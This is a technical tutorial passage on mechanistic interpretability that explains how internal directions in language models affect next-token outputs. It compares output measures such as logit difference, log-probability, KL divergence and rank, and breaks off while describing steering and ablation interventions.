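# Measuring how internal directions affect a language model's next-token outputs

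## What lies between a hidden state and a next-token probability?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every candidate next token, or piece of text. Between input and output are dozens of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations or hidden states. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies these internals, have found directions in the space of activations that track properties people can name, such as the language of a text. These directions may or may not affect the model's output. Researchers can test this by changing the activations along a direction and measuring which next-token scores change. They can also calculate from the model's weights which scores should change, which takes less computation. The two methods often agree but sometimes don't, and explaining why requires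 a fairly exact account of the arithmetic between a hidden state and the next-token probabilities.

### From text to the residual stream

Models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and Gemma 2's has about 256,000. Given the prompt "The language spoken in Paris is", a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities sum to 1, and a competent model gives a good share of the total to " French" (the leading space is part of the token).

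The computation at the position of each token $t$ starts with the token's learned vector, $h_0 = W_E[t]$, which is its row in the embedding matrix $W_E$. Older models add a second vector for the token's position in the text. Current models mostly handle position inside the attention step instead (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

Every layer $\ell$ then makes two additions to the vector, one from an attention block and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP):

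$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Nothing ever overwrites the vector. Writing $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what the two blocks of layer $k$ add, the state after the last layer $L$ is a plain running sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and builds its account of transformers around it. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

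Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads, and a single head adds to position $t$ the vector

$$\sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, W_O W_V\, x_{t'},$$

where $x_{t'}$ is the stream at position $t'$ (after a normalisation step), $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices, and the weights $A_{t,t'}$, which sum to 1, depend on how well a "query" vector computed at $t$ matches a "key" vector computed at $t'$. In the Paris prompt some head presumably has to carry information from the position of "Paris" to the position of "is", since the prediction comes out at "is". The MLP works on each position separately. In its standard form it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, with $\sigma$ a nonlinear function applied number by number.

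### From the residual stream to scores and probabilities

The last state passes through one more normalisation. The older version, LayerNorm, computes

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + \beta,$$

where $\mu(h)$ and $\sigma(h)$ are now the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $h$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which drops the centring and, as a rule, the bias:

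$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{s(h)}, \qquad s(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j h_j^2},$$

with $d$ the length of the vector. Geometrically, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain for LayerNorm, the division puts every vector at the same distance from the origin. Under RMSNorm, then, doubling the whole residual stream leaves the output where it was. Only the proportions among its parts matter.

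The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per vocabulary token (some papers use the transpose). Multiplying it by the normalised state gives one score per token, the logits, and the softmax turns these into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary contained only " French", " English" and " spoken", with logits 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The gap of 2 between the top logits makes " French" $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as " English". Adding 10 to all three logits would change neither that gap nor the probabilities, so the size of a measured effect can depend on whether it is reported in logits, logit differences or probabilities.

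Because the last state is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each token's logit is also a sum. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) splits the logit into one term for each attention block, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. This split is complicated by the divisor $s(h)$, which depends on all the terms together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the usual solution, which is to treat the divisor as a fixed number for a given input and fold $\gamma$ into the neighbouring weights. This causes no problems when describing a completed run, but it is less reliable when someone changes the stream by a lot, because the divisor then changes too and rescales every other contribution.

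### What a direction is, and where directions come from

A direction is a vector $d$ in the same space as the residual stream, usually scaled to length 1. The projection $d^\top h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along $d$, and adding $\alpha d$ to $h$ moves the activation along $d$. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction that can be used both to measure the concept and to change it. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. There is also no reason to expect a direction to line up with one coordinate of the stream, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole stream along with every matrix that interacts with it would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

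The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so its projection onto a direction can be split into each component's contribution. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) did this for a French direction in Gemma-2-9B. At layer 23, the largest contributions came from attention heads in that layer. Layer 23 and earlier MLPs also contributed noticeably at layer 29.

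The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means, which is the average activation over one set of prompts minus the average over another set that differs in the property of interest. A related method uses principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which the activations vary most. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, kept the top 150 such axes at each layer and picked the one that best separated sentences in two languages.

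A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the activations. Its weights also form a direction, which may differ from the difference of means. Suppose being French adds 1 to the first coordinate of a prompt's two-dimensional stream, while prompt length adds the same varying amount $n$ to both coordinates. The activations are then $(1+n,\, n)$ for French prompts and $(n,\, n)$ for the rest. If $n$ is balanced across the two sets, the difference of means is $(1, 0)$, which is the change that being French makes to the stream. The ideal probe is $(1, -1)$, which classifies perfectly because it cancels $n$. But adding this direction to the stream also lowers the second coordinate, which being French does not affect, so a direction that is good for detecting a property can be mediocre for adding that property to the stream.

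Unlike these two recipes, a sparse autoencoder does not need someone to name the property in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, $h \approx b + \sum_j c_j f_j$, with most $c_j$ equal to zero. Each $f_j$ is a candidate feature for someone to interpret afterwards. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries of 16,384 features per layer.

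The model's own weights give a direction for every token: the token's row in $W_U$, multiplied entry by entry by $\gamma$. At the last layer, the hidden state's projection onto this direction, divided by $s(h)$, is exactly the token's logit under RMSNorm. At earlier layers, this relation may not hold.

### Three claims about a "French" direction

Suppose a researcher takes activations at the last token of prompts like "The language spoken in Paris is". The researcher subtracts the average over Italian and German cities from the average over French cities and calls the result the French direction. People tend to conflate three claims about such a direction.

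The weakest claim is that the information can be decoded, meaning that projecting new prompts onto the direction separates French cities from the others. This is expected, since the prompt names the city. Decoding shows that the information has reached this position and layer, but it doesn't show whether any later computation depends on it.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) could read a property from a model's hidden states but could not reliably steer its answers with the same direction. They studied the realization effect, the finding that people take different risks after a loss that is still open than after one already settled. They computed the direction as a difference of means over 756 prompt pairs at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, and it separated open from settled outcomes on held-out prompts. They then added it while the model answered 648 questions about how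 much to bet. The median change in the bet was zero at every strength, and the mean rose slightly whether they pushed towards "settled" or towards "open". They tested only one layer of a small model, and the steering often spoiled the answer format. The choice of layer may matter a good deal, because *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of emotion in models that handle text, sound and images, found that the layers where a property reads out best are not the ones where steering works best.

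*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of how well two sets of activations separate strongly predict how well the difference of their means will steer, so decodability is still useful for predicting steering. The evidence is correlational, as the paper stresses.

A different claim is that the direction promotes certain output tokens. We can test this by multiplying the direction by the unembedding, sorting the vocabulary by the result, and checking whether " French" is near the top. This can distinguish two kinds of direction that decoding may confuse. A direction for text written in French should promote French words, whereas a direction for the answer to the Paris question should promote the English word " French". *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applied this calculation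 to features that respond to one language. Features from deeper layers promoted coherent vocabulary in that language, while those from shallow layers promoted generic or mixed tokens.

The strongest claim is causal, that changing the direction changes the output. Srivastav tested this for English and Chinese. Adding the language direction at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 0.994. With a random direction of the same size, the share was 0.027. This control is needed because a large enough change in any direction affects a model. *LangFIR* (2026) ran a different test, removing directions instead of adding them. It subtracted the top two features for a language at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which selectively worsened the model's next-token predictions for that language.

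Deng and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the Paris prompt, although they changed groups of features across many layers rather than one direction. When they asked Gemma 2 2B a question about China's language, switching off the features for China and amplifying those for Nigeria made " English" the most likely next token, at 71%. When they asked for the French translation of "love", swapping the French features for German ones made " Liebe" the most likely, at 68%.

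The causal claim does not depend on the token list. In Srivastav's tests on the same 24-layer Qwen model, steering from English to Spanish worked well at layers 5 to 7, where the sparse autoencoder results suggest the token lists might be a jumble. Those results come from other directions, so this is only a hint. But it is consistent with the number of layers remaining, since a direction at layer 5 can affect about nineteen later layers before the unembedding.

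### Direct and total effect

Suppose someone adds $\alpha d$ to the stream after layer $\ell$, at the last position of the prompt, and lets the rest of the model run. The change can reach the logits by two kinds of route:

```
direct:    change -> stays in the stream -> final normalisation
                  -> unembedding -> logits

indirect:  change -> later attention and MLP blocks
                  -> different additions to the stream
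                  -> final normalisation -> unembedding -> logits
```

In terms of the running sum, the last state changes by

$$\Delta h_L = \alpha d + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k).$$

The direct effect is the change the first term makes to the logits when every later block's output stays fixed. If the normalisation's divisor also stays fixed, the direct effect under RMSNorm is $\frac{\alpha}{s} W_U(\gamma \odot d)$, which is the token list from before up to a scale factor. The total effect is the full difference between the two runs, including changes in later blocks' outputs. The sum over later blocks can be much larger than the first term or cancel it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear earlier information by writing its negative, in which case a large direct effect could leave almost no total effect.

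The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at "is", so a change made at "Paris" can affect that prediction only through attention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes more generally how a small change at one position spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at that position and every later one. Tools such as the logit lens omit these effects by design, because they apply the unembedding directly to an intermediate state.

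A token list requires one matrix multiplication and no prompt, and a projection requires one run of the model. Interventions take much more compute, because researchers must run the later layers again for every prompt, layer and strength they test. Srivastav's study generated about 1.32 million sequences. Researchers therefore use token lists and projections to screen many directions, then intervene on the few that look promising. Only intervention measures a direction's total effect, and researchers judge the other two methods against it.

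## Which output should be measured: logit, log-probability, probability or rank?

To measure the effect of intervening on a direction, researchers run the model with and without the change, and the model produces a score for every token in each run. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens yields 128,000 pairs of scores, which researchers have to reduce to one number before they can compare directions, layers or intervention strengths. The same change can appear to have a large effect, a small one or none, depending on whether they measure the logit, log-probability, probability or rank.

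### Why a raw logit has no absolute meaning

In the earlier three-token example, adding 10 to every logit left the probabilities alone. The same holds for any constant $c$, because $e^c$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_w+c}}{\sum_v e^{z_v+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_w}}{e^{c}\sum_v e^{z_v}} = p_w.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so training doesn't determine the constant. A logit of 14 for " French" can mean that the token is nearly certain in one prompt and very unlikely in another. A direction can also shift all the logits together. If the rows of the unembedding share a component, adding that component to the final state raises every logit by about the same amount, so the logit of " French" rises but the probabilities barely change.

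The cure is to subtract something that rises by the same constant. The centred logit subtracts the mean over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

$$\tilde z_w = z_w - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} z_v.$$

The mean logit is a linear function of the final state, so subtracting the average row from $W_U$ once is enough to centre the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, does this by default. However, a token's centred logit can change while its probability stays almost the same, because the mean counts all tokens equally, including tens of thousands that have practically no chance of coming next. Lowering the logits of 100,000 such tokens by 1 would raise the centred logit of " French" by 0.78 but barely change its probability.

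Log-probability subtracts a different quantity, in which the tokens with high scores count most:

$$\log p_w = z_w - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}.$$

A logit difference is one token's logit minus another's. It exactly equals the difference between their log-probabilities, $z_a - z_b = \log p_a - \log p_b$, because the softmax normalizer, a sum over the vocabulary, is the same for both tokens and cancels. Papers therefore use "logit difference" and "log-probability difference" for the same number.

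### One change under every measure

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with logits 4, 3, 1 and 0, and an intervention changes only the logit of " English", raising it by 2.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " French" | 4 → 4 | 0.70 → 0.26 | −0.36 → −1.33 | 1 → 2 |
| " English" | 3 → 5 | 0.26 → 0.72 | −1.36 → −0.33 | 2 → 1 |
| " Arabic" | 1 → 1 | 0.035 → 0.013 | −3.36 → −4.33 | 3 → 3 |
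| " Dutch" | 0 → 0 | 0.013 → 0.005 | −4.36 → −5.33 | 4 → 4 |

Whether the intervention affected " French" depends on the measure. Its raw logit did not change, but its log-probability fell by 0.97 and it lost the top rank, because the intervention raised the logit of " English" by 2. The centred logit of " French" fell from 2 to 1.5, but only because the example's vocabulary is tiny. With 128,000 tokens, adding 2 to one logit raises the mean by 0.00002. The logit difference between " French" and " English" went from 1 to −1, while the difference between " French" and " Arabic" stayed at 3. " Arabic" and " Dutch" kept their ranks, although their probabilities fell by a factor of 2.6.

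That factor is the same for all three tokens that the intervention left alone. In general, if a change adds $\delta_v$ to the logit of each token $v$, then

$$\Delta \log p_w = \delta_w - \log \sum_v p_v\, e^{\delta_v},$$

with $p_v$ the probabilities before the change. Here the sum is $1 + 0.256\,(e^2 - 1) \approx 2.64$, and its logarithm is 0.97. Had " English" started at a probability of 0.001, the same push would have cost the other tokens less than 1%. The effect of a fixed push on the output therefore depends on the prompt. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) runs into this with a learned vector that it adds to the logits at every step. To interpret the vector, the paper does not read its entries directly and instead averages the log-probability shifts that it causes in generated text.

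KL divergence covers all four tokens at once:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P_v \log \frac{P_v}{Q_v}.$$

The divergence between $P$, the distribution before the intervention, and $Q$, the distribution after it, is 0.46. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The intervention moves " French" from rank 1 to rank 2, so its reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank, falls from 1 to 0.5. Hit@1 falls from 1 to 0, and hit@2 stays at 1.

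### What each measure leaves out

Probability is the easiest measure to explain, but when it is near 0 or 1, it changes little as the logit changes. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 0.001 to 0.007, 0.50 to 0.88, and 0.99 to 0.999. Log-probability has this problem only when the probability is near 1. From the same three starting points, adding 2 to the logit raises log-probability by 1.99, 0.57 and 0.009.

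Effects can be hard to compare using probabilities near 0 or 1. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments in language models, the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59% of test items. Shifts in probability were negligible on those items, so the paper measured log-probability ratios. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) tampered with a model's written reasoning and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell. When the answer flipped, the drop was close to its maximum of 1 regardless of the type of tampering, but the change in log-probability still distinguished the cases. The two measures ranked individual generations in almost the same order, so the choice between them mainly affected how large the effects appeared in that study.

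Heimersheim and Nanda give a more general argument for logits, based on a logit being the sum of the components' contributions. They imagine a component that always lowers the logits of repeated names by 1. It always adds 1 to the logit difference between the other name and the repeated one, but its effect on a probability depends on what the rest of the model is doing. They grant that this no longer holds when a component's output depends on how strongly the model already favours an answer.

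A logit difference compares two tokens without showing how likely either is relative to the rest of the vocabulary. If steering cut the probabilities of " French" and " English" from 0.70 and 0.26 to 0.0070 and 0.0026, their logit difference would stay at 1, even though the model would now almost always produce some other token. The logit difference can also improve when an intervention damages the model. Suppose a researcher patches activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in", where the model gives " Rome" 0.90 and " Paris" 0.01. The logit difference in favour of " Paris" is −4.5. A patch that damaged the model so badly that all tokens became equally likely would raise the difference to 0, which looks like most of the way to the right answer. But the log-probability of " Paris" would fall from −4.6 to about −10.8 in a vocabulary of 50,000. Heimersheim and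 Nanda warn about this case and advise checking the log-probability of each answer separately.

Sometimes there is no single natural alternative whose logit can be subtracted. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used ten levels of stated confidence and measured the logit of the level the model originally chose minus the mean logit of the other nine. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compared the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the mean logit over all options, on the grounds that some components help the correct answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones.

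KL divergence doesn't have that blind spot, but it doesn't show which tokens changed in probability or whether the change was desirable. It also weights each token by its probability in $P$. If an intervention raises " Liebe" from one in a million to one in a thousand and takes the difference evenly from everything else, the divergence is only about 0.001, although the log-probability of " Liebe" has risen by 6.9. KL divergence is therefore unsuitable for testing a direction suspected of promoting one particular rare word.

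Rank doesn't show how far apart the logits are. Doubling the four logits above to 8, 6, 2 and 0 raises the probability of " French" from 0.70 to 0.88 but leaves every rank unchanged. How many ranks a token moves also depends on how many other tokens have similar logits. Suppose the logits of 128,000 tokens followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. A gain of 0.1 would move a token in the middle of the list past some 2,500 others and a token at rank 100 past about 16, and it might not move a token at rank 2 at all. Reciprocal rank gives most weight to changes near the top, dropping by 0.5 when a token falls from rank 1 to 2 but by only 0.009 when it falls from 100 to 1,000. Hit@k records only whether the token is in the top k, so it misses any change that doesn't move the token across that threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a serious fault when many components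 each contribute a little, because the one that moves the token over the threshold gets all the credit. They consider it less of a problem in a final check of whether the model gives the right answer.

### What happened when researchers changed the measure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated several localisation experiments with different output measures. In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how much the output changes. One experiment tested an earlier hypothesis that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts about landmarks and similar subjects at the last token of the subject's name. Patching MLP outputs at that token had 4.33 times the effect of patching them at the name's middle tokens when the effect was measured in probability, but 1.22 times when it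 was measured in logit difference. The hypothesis therefore looks well supported under the first measure, but perhaps not under the second.

The softmax probably accounts for part of the gap. If a token starts at a probability of 0.001, raising its logit by 4 adds about eight times as much probability as raising it by 2. An effect twice as large inside the model therefore looks eight times as large when measured in probability.

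Zhang and Nanda also looked for attention heads in GPT-2 small that help or hinder it when completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had identified two heads that lower the score of the right name. Using probability, they missed one of them. The right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the run that received the patch, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Their cut-off for a notable effect, two standard deviations below the mean, was −0.027, and the missed head scored −0.022. When they swapped in three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005 and they found neither harmful head using probability, though logit difference still revealed both. KL divergence was inconsistent, revealing both heads when they altered the repeated name but neither when they altered the other two mentions.

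Dividing by a small probability is even worse. For arithmetic problems in the model GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda tried a published measure that divides the gain in probability by the starting probability. It peaked extremely sharply at a few layers, mostly because the starting probability was tiny.

The strongest effects depended less on the choice of measure. In a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, seven combinations of head and position were detected using logit difference, three using KL divergence and two using probability. The two heads detected using probability appeared under every measure and with both ways of corrupting the prompt. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and generally advise against probability. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, which takes almost no compute compared with running the model, and trusting logit difference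 when they conflict.

Some researchers prefer KL divergence, especially those who search for circuits, which are small subsets of a model's components that reproduce some behaviour. A common score for a circuit is the share of the full model's logit difference that it recovers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that this share can be negative or exceed 100%. A circuit that omits the heads that reduce the logit difference may score above 100%, and one that also lacks half the heads that increase it may score near 100% by chance. KL divergence counts any departure from the full model as an error, so it penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives this as a reason to prefer KL divergence, and reports that its automated search performed worse with logit difference.

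A newer comparison suggests that the choice of output measure is less decisive. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of equal-sized circuits and counted how often the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts got the better score. For circuits that automated methods had found in pretrained language models, this happened in 18.0% of pairs under KL divergence, 16.4% under logit difference and 17.6% under probability difference. For circuits that they built by editing known ones, the rates were 3.7%, 6.1% and 5.2%. The choice of replacement for components outside the circuit mattered more. Using zeros instead of activations from another prompt raised the KL divergence rate for the automatically found circuits from 18.0% to 41.2%. On nearly all tasks, they judged circuits by whether the circuit's answer agreed with the full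 model's, which is itself a top-rank measure. Some of the reversals may therefore reflect the difference between matching a distribution and matching its most likely token, as the paper acknowledges.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found a much stronger dependence in a neighbouring task, that of scoring each prompt token's influence on a generated token. The method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Over 120 questions, Nguyen computed the influence on the generated token's logit, log-probability and probability. The rankings of the prompt tokens agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The gradients explain why:

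$$\nabla \log p_w = \nabla z_w - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_w = p_w\, \nabla \log p_w.$$

Unlike the token's logit, log-probability also reflects effects on every competing token. At a single point, probability and log-probability rank the inputs identically, because their gradients differ only by the factor $p_w$, the token's probability. Along a path that factor changes, so measuring probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where the token is already likely.

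Sometimes the choice of measure makes hardly any difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) looked for the heads and neurons that matter when a model follows instructions, once with KL divergence on the output and once with the similarity of an internal vector to a reference. The two measures gave nearly identical maps of the important components. It would be rash to assume such agreement when it is easy to test for.

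### Answers with several tokens, spellings or synonyms

So far the answer has been one token. Many answers are longer, and the standard score for an answer $c$ after a prompt $x$, which *Mechanist* (2026) uses to compare right and wrong completions, is the sum

$$s(c \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|c|} \log p(c_t \mid x, c_{<t}),$$

where each token's probability depends on the answer's earlier tokens. This is the log-probability of the whole string. Every extra token adds a negative number, so the sum favours short answers. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that dividing by the number of tokens doesn't remove the bias and only makes it depend on how the tokeniser cuts up words. Suppose a model gives " Oslo" a probability of 0.3 as one token, and gives " Ljubljana" 0.2 for its first piece and 0.9 for the second. The sums are −1.20 and −1.71, which puts " Oslo" ahead. The averages are −1.20 and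 −0.86, and now " Ljubljana" wins, because its second piece was easy to guess from the first.

*From BERT to LLMs* (2025) tests whether models choose the right Chinese measure word. It places each candidate in the full sentence and averages the log-probabilities over the sentence, which reduces the effect of the candidate's length. Averaging doesn't correct for the other confound the paper names, which is that common words get higher log-probabilities whatever the context. Comparing the same answer before and after an intervention helps with both problems, because the answer's length and general frequency don't change.

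Scoring only the first token takes less compute than scoring the whole answer, but it works only if that token identifies the answer. New York and New Delhi, for example, both begin with " New". In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) dropped items from their steering tests when two candidate answers began with the same token.

Spelling needs similar care. " French" with a leading space and "French" without one are separate tokens with separate rows in the unembedding, and so are "Yes" and "yes". After the word "is" the model needs the version with the space, and after an opening bracket the one without. If steering makes a model start its answer on a new line, " French" may lose most of its probability to "French", and a measurement of " French" alone will show a collapse that no reader of the output would notice. *Rule vs.Consequence* adds up the probabilities of equivalent tokens before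 taking the logarithm:

$$\log \sum_{t \in A} p_t - \log \sum_{t \in U} p_t,$$

with $A$ containing "Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms and $U$ their opposites. The sets contain synonyms and capitalisations, but the paper lists no versions with a leading space.

Adding the probabilities of the answers in $A$ gives the probability that the model produces any one of them. Another option is to average their logits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares large sets of words for living and non-living things by subtracting the mean logit of one set from that of the other. It also tried averaging only the highest-scoring words, in case unsuitable words diluted the mean, and averaging probabilities, which gave values that were close together. The mean logit was stable across models, and it is easy to split among components because it is linear in the final state.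 But it counts a change in an unlikely word's logit as much as the same change in a likely word's, even if the output barely changes. If " French" has a logit of 5 and " Gallic" one of −3, raising " Gallic" by 4 raises their mean logit by 2 but the logarithm of their summed exponentials by only 0.018.

### Chance levels and control tokens

Unlike the other measures, ranks are comparable across layers and models whose logits have different scales, which makes them popular for reading intermediate layers. But it is hard to judge a rank without knowing how often a token would reach it by chance. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 lands in the top 100 with probability 100/128,000, or about 0.0008, which is roughly one hit in 1,000 prompts. This chance level depends on vocabulary size. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) lists sizes of 151,936 for Qwen2.5-1.5B,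 201,088 for GPT-OSS-120B and 256,000 for Gemma-2-2B, so a random token is about 1.7 times as likely to land in the top $k$ for Qwen2.5-1.5B as for Gemma-2-2B.

It rises quickly when a researcher tracks a set of words and keeps the best rank. For $m$ random tokens,

$$P(\text{best rank} \le k) \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{V}\right)^m, \qquad E[\text{best rank}] = \frac{V+1}{m+1}.$$

| Random tokens in the set | Chance of a hit@100 | Expected best rank |
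|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 64,000 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 11,600 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 1,270 |

In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the best-ranked of fifty words about France will be at around rank 2,500 by chance, even if the direction has nothing to do with France. Taking the best rank over layers as well multiplies the number of chances again, though by less than the number of layers, because neighbouring layers hold similar states. Two concepts with word lists of different lengths are comparable by best rank only if each has its own baseline.

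Real vocabularies differ from random draws because some tokens score high nearly everywhere. Miyashita decomposed the unembedding matrices of the three models into their dominant directions without running the models. In GPT-OSS-120B, the leading direction corresponds to punctuation and words such as "the", "and" and "to", so any hidden state with a large component in that direction raises the logits of all these tokens together, whatever the prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, the leading direction corresponds to English words in spellings from before the nineteenth century, which intuition about common tokens would not predict. This analysis covers only the weights, so how often such tokens rank high in use still has to be measured.

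Control tokens address both problems. The researcher picks tokens of the same kind as the target that have no reason to appear, puts them through the same procedure, and subtracts their score from the target's. Ni and Zou did this when they tested whether models that had given in to a majority still represented an unstated fact behind their own first answer. If the fact involved a country, the control was an unmentioned country from another question. They scored each name by the best rank among the first tokens of its main words, and reported the target's hit@100 minus the control's. In early data for one model, the control scored 0.02 to 0.05, while a single token drawn at random from the models' vocabularies would score only 0.0004 to 0.0008. Compared with that random-token level, a target hit rate of 0.05 would look like a large effect, even though an unrelated country can score as high.

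A good control matches the target in category, number of tokens and, as far as possible, frequency, and it shares no tokens with the target. For a word list, the control is many random lists of the same length made up of comparable words. The difference between target and control also depends on the threshold $k$. In Qwen3.5-4B, Ni and Zou's difference was 0.12 at $k=10$, 0.85 at $k=100$ and 0.70 at $k=500$. A target in the top list stays there when the list gets longer, so the drop from 0.85 to 0.70 means that the control had begun to enter the list too. In Gemma-4-E4B, the difference rose from 0.00 to 0.24 to 0.56 over the same thresholds, so reporting a single $k$ could make the effect look absent or large. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference at $k=100$ was a negligible 0.03, but the target's rank was 0.54 orders of magnitude (about 3.5 times) better than the control's. Comparing logarithms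 of ranks avoids the threshold and keeps the control.

### Choosing a measure

| What the researcher wants to know | Measure | What to check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change favour one answer over another? | Logit difference | The log-probability of each answer, in case the change only damaged the rival |
| Does a given token become more or less likely, for whatever reason? | Log-probability | Whether it started near a probability of 1; whether its own logit moved or its rivals' did |
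| How often will the model produce the token in use? | Probability | The starting probability, since equal pushes give unequal changes |
| How much does one component add to a token's score? | Logit difference, or centred logit if there is no natural rival | Whether the component raises many other tokens too |
| How far did the output move as a whole? | KL divergence | Which tokens moved, and rare target words separately |
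| Does the model's top choice change? | Rank 1, or the share of prompts where the top token changes | The margin between the top two tokens |
| Is a token among the leading candidates at some layer? | Hit@k at several values of $k$, or the logarithm of the rank | Control tokens and the chance level for the set's size |
| How near the very top does a token usually come? | Mean reciprocal rank | The full ranks, because falls far down the list hardly register |
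| Does the model favour any wording of an answer? | Logarithm of the summed probabilities | Versions with and without a leading space |
| Does the model favour an answer of several tokens? | Summed log-probability, compared before and after the change | Length and tokenisation, if the answers differ in either |

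## How is the effect of a direction measured by changing it?

After choosing an output measure, researchers run the model twice, once normally and once with the activations changed along the direction, and compare the outputs. They can remove the activations' component along the direction, add to it, or replace it with its value from another prompt. Researchers use these changes to test different things, so a direction can have a large effect in one experiment and none in another.

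### Four ways to change an activation

Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 and $h$ the residual stream at one layer and token position. The standard interventions change the projection $v^\top h$ and leave the rest of $h$ unchanged.

| Intervention | New activation | New projection onto $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | $h + \alpha v$ | $v^\top h + \alpha$ |
| Ablation by projection | $h - v v^\top h$ | 0 |
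| Mean ablation | $h + (v^\top \mu - v^\top h)\,v$ | $v^\top \mu$, with $\mu$ the average activation over a reference set |
| Patching along $v$ | $h + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h)\,v$ | $v^\top h_A$, with $h_A$ the activation on another prompt $A$ |

Suppose the projection onto the French direction is about 6 on prompts about French cities and 2 on prompts about Italian and German cities, with an average of 3 over the whole reference set. The prompt "The language spoken in Rome is" starts at 2. Steering with $\alpha = 4$ raises the projection to 6, and patching in the projection from the Paris prompt also gives 6. On a prompt that starts at 3.5, steering would give 7.5 and patching would still give 6.

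Ablation sets the projection to 0, which in this example is lower than on any ordinary prompt, so it makes the Rome prompt less French than Italian prompts normally are. Mean ablation avoids this by setting the projection to the mean, 3. The ablation formula works only if $v$ has length 1. If $v$ had length 2, the formula would multiply the projection by −3 instead of setting it to 0.

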